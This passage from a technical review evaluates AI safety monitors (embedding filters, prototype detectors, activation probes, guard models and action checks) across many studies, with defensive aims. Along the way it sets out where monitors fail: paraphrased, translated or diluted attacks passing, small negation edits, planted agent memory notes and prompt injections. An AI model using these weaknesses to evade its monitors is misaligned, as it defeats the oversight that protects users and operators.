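English speakers would get more false alarms, while more attacks in Arabic would pass. A drift monitor with English references raises an alarm when similarity is low, so it would instead give more false alarms on harmless Arabic text. Setting a separate threshold for each language corrects the general shift in scores, but it cannot separate harmful and harmless prompts whose scores overlap within one language.

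Alanova and colleagues also measured how many attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5-turbo. On average, the monitor cut successful attacks by 96.2% on the benchmark from the codebook's collection and by 18.6% on Aegis 2.0. On the first benchmark, the published success rates for M2M100's Russian translations imply that the monitor blocked 492 of 500 harmful prompts, but it caught 22.2% at a 1% false-positive rate. The 96.2% reduction must therefore have come from a much looser threshold, which would also block many harmless prompts.

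All the foreign-language prompts were translations from English, so the study does not show how the monitor handles attacks originally written in Arabic or Chinese, which might use different wording or refer to local events. Russian, Chinese and Arabic are also widely used, and in ALEE encoders did worse in rarer languages.

### Why a larger codebook also raised false alarms

Alanova and colleagues tested whether storing more examples helps the monitor catch attacks it would otherwise miss. They ran it with a quarter of the codebook and then with larger shares. The table compares a quarter of the codebook with the whole for English prompts.

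| Benchmark | Recall, quarter | Recall, full | False positives, quarter | False positives, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the codebook | 94.8% | 98.1% | 63.2% | 80.1% |
| Templated attacks | 82.4% | 94.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 62.0% | 80.0% | 28.0% | 55.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.9% | 28.8% | 5.5% | 11.8% |

The score is a text's similarity to the nearest codebook entry, so a new entry can cause more texts to be flagged, including harmless ones, but never fewer. Among templated attacks, the texts near a new entry are mostly other attacks, so recall rises with few extra false alarms. On the benchmark from the same collection as the codebook, harmful and harmless prompts overlap so much that the larger codebook raised recall by 3 percentage points and the false positive rate by 17.

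An operator can raise the threshold to remove the extra false alarms, but this also loses some of the extra recall. The study doesn't report recall at a 1% false-positive rate for the smaller codebooks, so it isn't clear whether the additional entries improved the monitor or had much the same effect as lowering its threshold. To find out, an operator would need to adjust the threshold after each expansion until the false-positive rate returns to its previous level, then compare recall.

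## When do these monitors work, and how easily do they fail?

Embedding monitors work best on harmful texts that resemble examples the operator already has. The codebook that Alanova and colleagues built, for example, caught most templated attacks but few of the harmful prompts in its most varied benchmark. Better reference texts and a fine-tuned encoder can greatly improve detection, but mostly on texts like those used to build the monitor.

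### Prototypes and a fine-tuned encoder

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, describe a detector that comes close to a trained classifier. They built it in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 on about 16,000 pairs of texts. Training pulled two harmful or two harmless texts together, and pushed a harmful and a harmless text apart.
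2. A clustering program sorted the harmful examples into 4 to 12 groups and did the same for the harmless ones. The average embedding of each group became a prototype.
3. For each new text, the detector measures the cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_h, and to the nearest harmless one, d_b.

The probability of harm is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((d_h − d_b)/T))

where T is a constant that controls how sharply p responds to the difference. If d_h is 0.20, d_b is 0.10 and T is 0.1, then p is 0.27. A harmless text on a dangerous topic can therefore pass if it is even closer to a harmless prototype. A codebook that stores only harmful texts can't make this comparison.

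Qiu and Li compared the detector with a linear classifier that used the same embeddings and many more labelled examples (51,846 instead of 15,846 on WildGuardMix).

| Test data | Accuracy, prototypes | Accuracy, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (single prompts) | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak (single prompts) | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTails (questions with answers) | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs (disguised requests) | 89.7% | 95.3% |
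| Average when tested on a different dataset | 71.9% | 70.3% |

On the first two datasets, the detector was only 0.30 percentage points behind. Much of this success came from fine-tuning, because the prototypes reached only about 79% on both datasets with the original encoder. The fine-tuned encoder has in effect learned to classify, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose encoder would do as well.

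The detector was also 9 to 24 points more accurate than Llama Guard 3, but Qiu and Li adapted the detector to each dataset and used Llama Guard 3 as released. The detector flagged about 5% of harmless prompts in WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which is too many for a service where harmful prompts are rare.

### What happens on new data

The last row of the table averages 12 tests in which Qiu and Li built a detector on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. The prototypes were slightly more accurate than the classifier because they raised fewer false alarms (33% compared with 47%), but they missed more harmful texts (26% compared with 17%). Neither method did well enough to monitor unfamiliar traffic.

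These averages are somewhat inflated because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts, and both detectors scored above 90% when trained on one and tested on the other, in either direction. Without those two tests, average accuracy was 68.0% for the prototypes and 66.1% for the classifier. Flagging every text would have scored 63% on TomGibbs and 55% on BeaverTails.

TomGibbs also contains conversations in which the user has a harmless goal but uses harmful-sounding words. Qiu and Li checked each turn together with the user's earlier messages, and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn triggered an alarm. The prototype detector flagged none of the 168 entirely harmless conversations but 45% of the 160 with harmful-sounding words. The classifier flagged every conversation. Both results depended on when training stopped, and at an earlier stage the prototype detector flagged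 every conversation too.

### A monitor for coding agents

Nautilus Compass, Wang's drift monitor for coding agents, compares each user prompt with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. It averages the prompt's cosine similarity to the three closest good descriptions, does the same for the three closest bad ones, and subtracts the bad average from the good. It raises an alarm if the result is below −0.032 or if the prompt's similarity to any bad description is at least 0.538.

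For example, suppose the top three good matches have cosines of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42, and the top three bad matches have 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49. The averages are 0.46 and 0.51, so the score is −0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm.

Wang improved the monitor in four steps, testing it each time on the same 50 good and 50 bad prompts.

| Change | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: abstract maxims as references | 0.506 |
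| Rewrite the references as concrete actions | 0.793 |
| Use the three closest references instead of an overall average | 0.794 |
| Replace a small Chinese encoder with BGE-M3 | 0.835 |
| Add ten bad examples modelled on the test's errors | 0.923 |

The original reference texts were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness". The new ones were first-person sentences about specific tasks, such as checking that a website responds after an update. Replacing the maxims with these sentences raised the AUC by 0.29, while changing the encoder raised it by 0.04. Wang concludes that the choice of reference texts matters more than the encoder.

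That is good practical advice, but the evidence is one comparison of two encoders, made after the references had already improved. Rewriting the references also made them more specific, so grammar may not explain the whole gain.

The final AUC of 0.923 would probably be lower on new prompts, because the last step used errors from the test itself. The best accuracy, 84%, has the same problem, and it also depends on the threshold that worked best for those 100 prompts. Wang's abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real coding sessions, but the paper later says the results of that test are still to come.

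The monitor also scores the user's prompts, not the agent's replies. It can warn that a prompt invites a known mistake, but it would miss an agent that drifts while the user's prompts stay ordinary. To test whether the warnings helped, Wang added them to 20 risky prompts for each of six language models. A seventh model rated their behaviour, and the average rating barely changed, from 0.830 to 0.840 out of 1. The rating for resisting claims about agreements that never happened rose more, from 0.800 to 0.871.

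### A filter built from 86 questions

A monitor can also store a single reference point, the average embedding of the texts it should accept. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested this on a Japanese chatbot about export controls in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, a workshop paper that CEUR-WS published in March 2026. They averaged the embeddings of 86 expert-written questions into a centroid. The filter refuses any prompt whose cosine similarity to the centroid is below a threshold, which keeps off-topic and dangerous prompts away from an expensive language model.

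The filter's performance depended heavily on the encoder. When Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 off-topic prompts into English, the filter refused all of them with three of the five encoders, 82% with BGE-M3 and 79% with a small Sentence-BERT model. When they altered off-topic prompts to look relevant, the filter still refused at least 98% with the largest encoder. With the other four, refusals fell to between 9% and 71% in the hardest version of the test. For three of those four, a classifier trained on the same kind of embeddings refused more.

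The near-perfect result is hard to judge because the researchers did not test the filter on new, legitimate questions, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 100%. They suggest that extra words push a prompt away from a tight cluster of legitimate questions. If so, the filter might also refuse a legitimate question that is longer than the 86 examples or worded differently. An operator could check this by leaving some of the 86 questions out of the example set and counting how many of them the filter refuses.

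### Does harmless rewording change the result?

A useful monitor should give about the same score to two texts that mean the same thing. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) tested how well encoders handle rewording by having the language model Gemma 3 paraphrase the texts in standard embedding tests. They ran each test six times with different random paraphrases. The table gives the average rank correlation (out of 100) with human similarity ratings on nine English datasets.

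| Encoder | Original texts | Paraphrased texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 | 79.9 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.4 | 79.3 |
| e5-mistral-7b | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.4 | 75.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Scores fell by an average of 2.7 points across seven kinds of task, including search and clustering. The largest fall, 5.8 points, was in sorting bank customers' questions by intent. Frank and Afli suspect that this kind of classification relies on keywords that paraphrasing removes. If they are right, safety monitors could have the same problem, because they also classify short requests.

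Larger encoders were not more stable. Scores fell by 4.2 points for the Qwen3 encoder with 0.6 billion parameters and by 5.0 for the one with 8 billion. Scores were more stable on longer texts. On a dataset of news articles averaging 461 words, paraphrasing slightly raised the average score.

These losses are modest, and imperfect paraphrases may explain part of them. Language models rated the English paraphrases as close in meaning, but people did not check them. The averages also don't show how often a rewording would move a text across a monitor's threshold. If every score drops slightly, the correlation can stay high even though a fixed threshold would miss more attacks.

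### Too sensitive to wording and too insensitive to meaning

An encoder's embedding can shift too much for a paraphrase and too little for a reversal, as Frias found with freely worded instructions, because the same distance measures both changes. Training an encoder to be more stable does not necessarily help, since it may also make the encoder less sensitive to changes in meaning.

Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, trained a small network to make embeddings more stable. It compresses each 768-number embedding from the language model BERT to 128 numbers. For each training sentence, a program altered 70% of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) by deleting them, masking them or replacing them with synonyms. Training moved the embeddings of the original and altered versions closer together and pushed those of other sentences away.

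The researchers then altered 3,000 new sentences and tried to match each one to its original.

| Change to 90% of content words | New network | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with synonyms | 90% | 84% |
| Masked | 66% | 16% |
| Deleted | 47% | 13% |

This stability is impressive, but some of it may be undesirable in a monitor. If a program deletes the first and third words of "Delete the old backups" and "Keep the old backups", both become "the backups". Training would then pull the embeddings of these opposite instructions towards the same point.

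Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that heavy changes may alter a sentence's meaning, and they did not test the network on practical tasks. Greater stability helps a monitor only if it improves the selective-sensitivity gap between harmless rewordings and changes of meaning. An operator should measure this gap before adopting such a network.

### Average cases and worst cases

The paraphrase tests measure average-case robustness, or how well an encoder handles typical changes. A monitor is robust in the worst case only if it gives the right verdict for every allowed change.

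A monitor can catch most rewordings of harmful requests and still miss at least one rewording of many requests. Suppose it catches 95% of rewordings, and each request has 20. If the misses were independent, the monitor would catch all 20 versions for only 36% of requests (0.95²⁰). Real misses tend to cluster on the same requests, so the true share would probably be higher, but it could still be far below 95%.

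Average-case figures are a reasonable guide to a monitor's performance only when people aren't trying to avoid detection. Someone who knows which encoder the monitor uses can word harmful text so that its embedding lies far from the known examples.

Testing more rewordings of a request gives a better estimate of a monitor's worst-case performance but can't establish it, because there are too many possible wordings to test.

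### What a proof can guarantee

Certified robustness replaces testing with a mathematical proof that every point in some region of the embedding space gets the same verdict. For a codebook monitor, the carry-over bound provides a simple proof. Suppose a text scores 0.80 and the threshold is 0.66. Moving its embedding by 0.14 can lower the score by at most 0.14, so the monitor also flags every text whose embedding is within that distance.

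A distance of 0.14 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Many paraphrases are farther away than that, so the proof doesn't cover them. But the proof may cover a one-word edit that makes a long text harmless, and it then guarantees that the monitor will flag the harmless version.

*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with two classifiers trained on sentence embeddings. One recognised questions about whether the user was talking to a robot, and the other recognised medical questions. Both were about 94% accurate. The researchers drew a box around each relevant training sentence's embedding and used a program called a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gave every point in the box the same label.

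They also made copies of the sentences with changes such as typos and missing words, and counted how many copies fell inside any of the boxes.

| Size of box | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: altered copies inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: altered copies inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.005 each way) | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Larger (0.05 each way) | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |

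The small boxes are easy to prove safe but contain almost no new sentences. Of 11,209 altered medical questions, only 10 fell inside one. Larger boxes contain many more, but the verifier could prove few or none of these boxes safe. It has to rule out errors everywhere in a box, and because the embeddings had 30 dimensions, making a box ten times wider in every dimension multiplies its volume by 10³⁰.

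Casadio and colleagues call the underlying problem the embedding gap. Every sentence has an embedding, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, and there is no general way to convert a region back into the sentences it contains. A proof about a region may therefore cover very few real sentences.

A region may also contain the wrong sentences. In one example, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as a question about whether someone enjoys conversation, which no longer asks about a robot. If both embeddings fell in a proved region, the classifier would certainly mislabel one of them. Sentences from the other class rarely fell inside proved regions in the paper's own tests. With the version of the robot classifier that had the most proved regions, 101 of 40,270 altered sentences from the other class did, and with the medical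 classifiers, none of 12,709 did.

Small edits could cause more trouble for safety monitors, because they can reverse whether a text is harmful. Some of the altered robot questions had an added "not", and the researchers treated them as having the same intent as the originals. That is reasonable when the task is to recognise a question about robots, but not when a monitor has to tell "Delete the backups" from "Do not delete the backups".

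Better-shaped regions contain more altered questions and are easier to verify. When Casadio and colleagues drew each box around a robot question and several altered versions of it, the boxes contained 47.7% of the altered copies, compared with 38.5% for plain boxes of similar volume. A more precise verifier proved guarantees for 11.7% of these boxes, compared with 1.8% of the plain ones. Training the classifier on the points it handled worst in each box raised that share to 45.1%, which still left more than half of the boxes without a guarantee.

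### Which defences remain?

An operator can run several encoders and raise an alarm if any of them flags a text. How much this helps depends on how often they miss the same texts. Two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same ones. False alarms also add up, so each monitor needs a stricter threshold, which lowers its recall.

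Qiu and Li found that their prototype detector and classifier made some different errors even though they used the same encoder. Using different encoders could make the errors vary more, but most encoders get similar contrastive training, and many do poorly on negation, roles and numbers. An operator should therefore measure how many attacks get past every monitor, especially among small edits.

Retraining is most useful when the operator has examples of what the monitor gets wrong, but it can improve a training measure without improving detection. Qiu and Li trained their encoder further to separate different kinds of harmful text. The groups became much more distinct, but the prototype detector's AUC on WildGuardMix fell from 0.986 to 0.961.

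Changes to reference texts need testing too. Nautilus Compass can propose new references and weights based on users' feedback, and it adopts them only if they raise the AUC by more than 0.005. This safeguard is sensible as long as the test prompts are separate from the feedback.

Even with extra encoders or retraining, embedding-based monitors still need to be paired with something that reads the text. Rzepka and colleagues describe a common setup where a fast filter settles the clear cases and a slower model checks the uncertain ones. If a service handles ten million texts a day and the filter sends 5% of them to the slower model, that model has to read 500,000 texts a day.

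If the filter confidently passes a harmful text, the second reader never checks it. A small edit that makes a text harmful can cause this error. To estimate how often it happens, an operator can send a random sample of passed texts to the second reader. The operator can also send it every action with serious consequences, such as a payment or deletion, whatever the embedding score.

The second model also has to suit the task. Wang replaced the cosine comparison in Nautilus Compass with a model that reads the prompt and a reference together. The AUC rose by only 0.0008, while the time per prompt rose from 0.16 to 5.9 seconds. Wang attributes the small gain to the references, which are short and give the model little detail to compare with the prompt. Another likely reason is that the model was trained to rank search results, so it measures whether two texts are relevant to each other rather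 than whether a request breaks a rule.

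## What representation should a safety monitor use?

The main alternatives to a single embedding keep more of the text or different information about it. Most cost more to run or need access that some operators don't have.

| Representation | What it keeps | What the operator needs | Cost of each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector for each token | Word-level detail | An encoder and a reference text | One run of a small model, plus many comparisons |
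| Entailment model | Both texts in full | A trusted reference text | One model run for each pair |
| Guard model | The whole text | A language model that judges safety | One language model run |
| Activation probe | What the monitored model has computed about the text | Access to that model's activations | Almost nothing extra |
| Action record | Tool, arguments, source and permission | Control over how the agent calls its tools | Ordinary software |

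### Comparing texts token by token

The smallest change to an embedding monitor is to skip the pooling step and store a vector for every token. To compare two texts, the monitor matches each token in the first to the token in the second with the highest cosine similarity, then combines these similarities into one score.

Comparing token vectors can detect a role reversal that pooling hides. In the earlier example, "The tiger bites the snake" and its reversal had the same average vector, so their cosine was 1. But "tiger" had the vector (1, 0, 1) as the biter and (1, 0, −1) as the animal bitten, and these have a cosine of 0. The biting tiger's closest match in the reversed sentence is the biting snake, (0, 1, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. The bitten snake's best match also has a cosine of 0.5, so the token-level score is 0.5. Real token vectors change much less with a word's role, so the score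 would drop less in practice.

If the monitor averages the match scores, a small edit to a long text still has little effect. Changing one token in 500 lowers the average by at most 2/500, or 0.004, when the other vectors stay the same. Using the worst match instead would reveal a single changed word, but a harmless paraphrase also leaves some words without a close match. Token-level comparison therefore seems best suited to texts that should have nearly the same wording.

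Koomullil suggests comparing token distances by type of entity where details such as a dose or a legal jurisdiction matter, but does not test the idea. It would take more storage, because a 500-token text needs 500 vectors instead of one.

### Reading two texts together

An entailment model can compare a claim directly with the evidence for it. Koomullil tested this approach on short answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. The test altered one claim in each of 300 answers, for example by negating it, and left another 203 answers unchanged. A panel of three language models judged by majority vote that 264 of the altered answers contradicted their sources.

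The check has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. GPT-5 reads each claim with all the source paragraphs and decides whether they support it, contradict it or do neither.
3. The check blocks the answer if the sources contradict too much of it or support too little.

The cosine check used for comparison blocks an answer when no source paragraph is similar enough to it.

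| Check | Altered answers caught | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Support and contradiction, best setting | 100% | 6.4% |
| Support and contradiction, first planned setting | 100% | 22.7% |
| Contradiction only | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.85 | 99.2% | 23.2% |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.90 | 100% | 26.6% |

The 6.4% figure comes from the best of 11 settings in the third round of the study. The combined check was only slightly better than cosine similarity at the originally planned setting. The contradiction-only check is stronger evidence for entailment because it used one fixed threshold and still blocked few unaltered answers. But GPT-5 was also on the panel that selected the altered answers, which probably made them easier for it to catch.

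GPT-5 blocked 6.4% of unaltered answers when it saw all the evidence together, and 35% when it judged each claim against one paragraph at a time. Some correct answers combine facts from two paragraphs, so neither paragraph supports them alone.

A smaller model may not do as well. The entailment model that Frias tried on rewritten instructions scored close to chance on one of two test sets. Running a large model on every claim is slow and expensive, so an operator may have to reserve it for texts with serious consequences.

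Entailment also requires a trusted reference. It suits a guard that compares a rewritten instruction with the original, but a new user prompt has no trusted version to compare against. For rewrites, the guard should check entailment in both directions. "Back up the server and email the owner" implies "Back up the server", so a guard that checks only whether the original implies the rewrite would approve a rewrite that drops the second task.

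### Guard models and activation probes

Guard models and activation probes don't need a reference text.

*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on diffusion language models, which produce a text by refining all of it over several steps. A linear probe scores the model's activations at each step, and a larger probe makes the decision if too many scores fall close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

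The table compares this monitor with a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data. Each score is the average of the F1 for safe texts and the F1 for unsafe texts, out of 100, where F1 combines precision and recall. The ranges cover different monitored models and two versions of the larger probe.

| Training data | Test data | Llama Guard 3 | D²-Monitor |
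|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 89.9 | 83.4–89.5 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 90.4 | 87.2–90.4 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 80.4 | 71.6–75.3 |
| WildGuardMix | OpenAI-Moderation | 74.5 | 66.8–70.5 |

On familiar data, the probes roughly matched the guard for most of the monitored models, though the probes had less than 0.05% as many parameters as the guard. They can be this small because a model with 8 or 16 billion parameters has already processed the text. On new data, the guard scored 4 to 9 points higher.

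Probes sometimes transfer well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on artificial data reached a mean AUC above 0.91 on real-world data, about the same as medium-sized language-model monitors. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes outperformed two guard models and three general models, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, though newer language models might reverse that result. Because the findings are mixed, testing both methods on the operator's own traffic is more useful than preferring one in general.

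A probe also needs more upkeep. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model represents text. An operator should therefore retest the probe after every update, even one unrelated to safety.

### Probes in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published work in January 2026 on probes for their commercial models. Their designs run a probe on all traffic and a language model on a small share of it.

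Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

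z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that running a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month without acting on its flags. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, so its false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run an earlier classifier on every exchange. In roughly 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one serious vulnerability.

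The probe's and the classifier's errors were also more independent of each other than those of two classifiers, and combining the two methods worked better than combining two classifiers. This suggests that an operator gains more from adding a different representation than from adding a second model of the same kind.

A probe can have the same dilution problem as an embedding. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the harmful requests were next to large amounts of ordinary code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

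| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with learned token weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging over all the tokens left the short request with little effect on the score. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoided this, but with so many tokens, some harmless ones were almost certain to score high. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so a few high scores close together can raise an alarm. The researchers trained it only on short prompts, so a better way of combining tokens can help even without long training examples.

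The selected probe missed 42.5% of automatically disguised requests, compared with 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers therefore tested a combination that uses the probe's score when it is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, partly because of these findings.

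### Checking the action instead of the text

A monitor that reads text has to infer what an agent will do. When the agent calls a tool, software can check the call itself. A useful record of the call includes the tool's name and arguments, the source of the instruction, and the permission that covers the call.

Koomullil tested this with GPT-5 as an agent that managed files. Five kinds of rule covered details such as a file's location, owner and age, and the number of deletions allowed. Koomullil originally planned to use prompt injections, but the agent almost never followed them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into its runs.

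The rules blocked 12 of the 18 actions (67%). A deny-list, which blocks commands that match forbidden patterns, stopped 5 (28%). Of the six actions that passed the rules, five were deletions within the allowed number, and one moved a recent file in a task whose rules didn't cover the age of moved files. Only 13 of the 18 actions targeted something a rule was meant to cover, and the rules stopped 12 of those. The gaps were in the choice of rules, and an operator can add more rules after reading the log.

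Neither method blocked any of six legitimate destructive actions, such as deletions. Six cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a true false-alarm rate as high as 39% could plausibly produce none.

Exact records can also provide training data for a monitor. Many agents store notes from earlier tasks, and a false or planted note can change their later actions. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, run a task twice from the same point, once with the original notes and once with one note made harmless. A language model extracts the next action from each run, and a program compares the two records on three points:

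- the tool
- the arguments, such as a destination or a search filter
- the required calls, their order and the intended output

The researchers make these comparisons separately when they prepare the training data, but a difference on any point produces the same label, "action change". The live monitor predicts that label and three others about the results of the task, so it doesn't score tool, arguments and order separately. An operator who wants to know which part changed would have to train the monitor with a separate label for each.

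With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, DriftGuard caught between 55% and 73% of the notes that had caused a change, at a 10% false-positive rate. Claude Opus 5, prompted with examples, caught between 40% and 56%. But a 10% false-positive rate is too high for most services. In the benchmark with the fewest notes that had caused a change, where they made up 4.1% of the total, about one alarm in five would be correct.

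A monitor can see from a record what an agent is about to do, but it needs a description of the agent's job to decide whether the action is appropriate. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intent profile with fields for the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and boundaries. A language model judges requests or actions against the profile.

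The Microsoft team tested the profile on 887 artificial interactions with 35 agents. The task was to classify each interaction as a legitimate request, a request outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse or an attack. The model's average F1 was 43% when it was given only the interaction, 45% when it was also given the company's policies and the agent's settings, and 79% when the same information was organised into a profile. The test itself may explain part of this gain, because its labels use the same idea of an agent's proper scope as the profile does.

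A second, more independent test used about 10,500 simulated runs of four agents, including one for banking, and checked whether each attack had achieved its goal. All the monitors used GPT-4o.

| What the monitor used | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run only | 0.843 | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| The run and the agent's settings | 0.897 | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| The run and the intent profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% |
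| AlignmentCheck: the run and the user's request | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% |

The profile monitor gave the best ranking, but AlignmentCheck was much more precise at the fixed threshold used for the last two columns. The published figures imply that AlignmentCheck flagged about 1% of the runs without a successful attack, and the profile monitor about 9%. Copty and colleagues report that the profile monitor did particularly well at low false-positive rates, but they don't give its recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which an operator would need to choose between the two.

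### What one run cannot show

Some failures cannot be detected from the text alone. If a customer asks a company's assistant for the delivery address on file and the assistant gives another customer's address, the exchange can look exactly like a correct one.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the best result that any monitor can achieve if it sees only one run. Let P₀ be the distribution of exchanges without a leak and P₁ the distribution of exchanges with one. If A is the set of exchanges that the monitor approves, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on clean and leaking exchanges) is

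BA = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of exchanges. The last bracket therefore cannot exceed TV, and

BA ≤ ½ + ½TV

If leaked addresses look just like correct ones, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0 and no monitor can be more than 50% accurate. If TV is 0.4, the limit is 70%. A larger model doesn't raise the limit. An embedding monitor's limit may be lower, because it has to classify all texts with the same embedding the same way.

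Xu also measured how close monitors come to the limit. In the easiest case, the leaked value had the wrong type, such as a blood type in place of an address. TV was 1, and a 20-line program that checked each value against a list scored 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%.

Most of that shortfall arose because the prompt didn't specify what to check. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind for the field raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8% for the seven models that took both tests, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. The nine models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models might need less help. Adding a specific question is still an easy way to improve any monitor that reads text.

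When the leaked value is plausible, the monitor needs more information, which it could get by having the system rerun the request with other customers' data changed and checking whether the answer changes. The table gives average balanced accuracy, with six to nine models in each test.

| Information | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (the model imagines a second run) |
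| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

Both the information and the rule were necessary. Comparing an answer with a stored value has the same weakness as comparing a tool call with an approved record. When the models compared only the requested field across two runs, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared the whole answer, they caught 90.4% of leaks outside the requested field but also flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges.

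### A layered check for one payment

Suppose a user with account A tells an assistant "Transfer 500 to account B". The assistant rewrites the instruction and passes it to an agent that makes payments. A monitor can check this in four steps:

1. **Normalise and decode.** Software replaces look-alike characters, removes invisible ones, decodes common formats such as Base64, and writes "5,000.00" as 5000. It keeps the original as well.
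2. **Filter by embedding.** A codebook looks for familiar attacks. A high score adds further checks, but a low score never exempts a payment from them.
3. **Read in full.** A language model reads the original and the rewrite together and answers separate questions about the amount, the payer and payee, and whether the user still wants the payment.
4. **Check the action's fields.** Before the payment tool runs, software compares the call with the payment that the user approved: 500, from A, to B.

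The table follows three faulty rewrites through these steps. None of them uses an encoding, so the first step leaves them unchanged.

| Rewrite | Embedding filter | Question that should reveal the change | Field check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer 5000 to account B | Probably passes | Is the amount the same? | Blocks: the amount is not 500 |
| Transfer 500 from account B | Probably passes | Are the payer and payee the same? | Blocks: the payer is not A |
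| Do not transfer 500 to account B | Probably passes | Does the user still want the payment? | Has no payment call to check |

The negated version would leave the payment unmade. Software can detect this by looking for approved payments without a matching call.

Dropping a negation is more dangerous. If the user writes "Do not transfer 500 to account B" and the rewrite loses "Do not", the agent will try to make the payment. The field check will block it as long as the list of approved payments is correct. But a language model that fills in that list from the user's sentence could misread the negation and approve the payment. A confirmation screen that shows the payer, payee and amount avoids this risk.

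The field check can also stop a prompt injection. If the agent reads "Transfer 500 to account B" on a web page and tries to make the transfer, the check blocks it because it matches no approved payment.

### Testing each layer

An operator can test these layers with minimal pairs based on the instructions that the service actually receives:

1. Write several harmless rewordings of each instruction, and one harmful edit for each distinction that matters. Add encoded, translated and code versions of both the harmless and the harmful texts.
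2. Use some instructions to set thresholds and the rest for testing. Keep all versions of an instruction in the same group.
3. Set each threshold so that the layer flags a fixed share of the harmless texts, such as 1%.
4. Measure recall separately for each kind of edit, then measure the false-positive rate again on the test group.
5. Run all the layers together and count the harmful edits that pass every one.

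Recall should be reported separately for each kind of edit, because a good average can hide a complete failure on numbers or roles. The test also needs enough harmless texts to estimate the false-alarm rate. Ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless texts are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If the monitor catches all 300 harmful edits of one kind, its true miss rate for that kind is probably below 1%.

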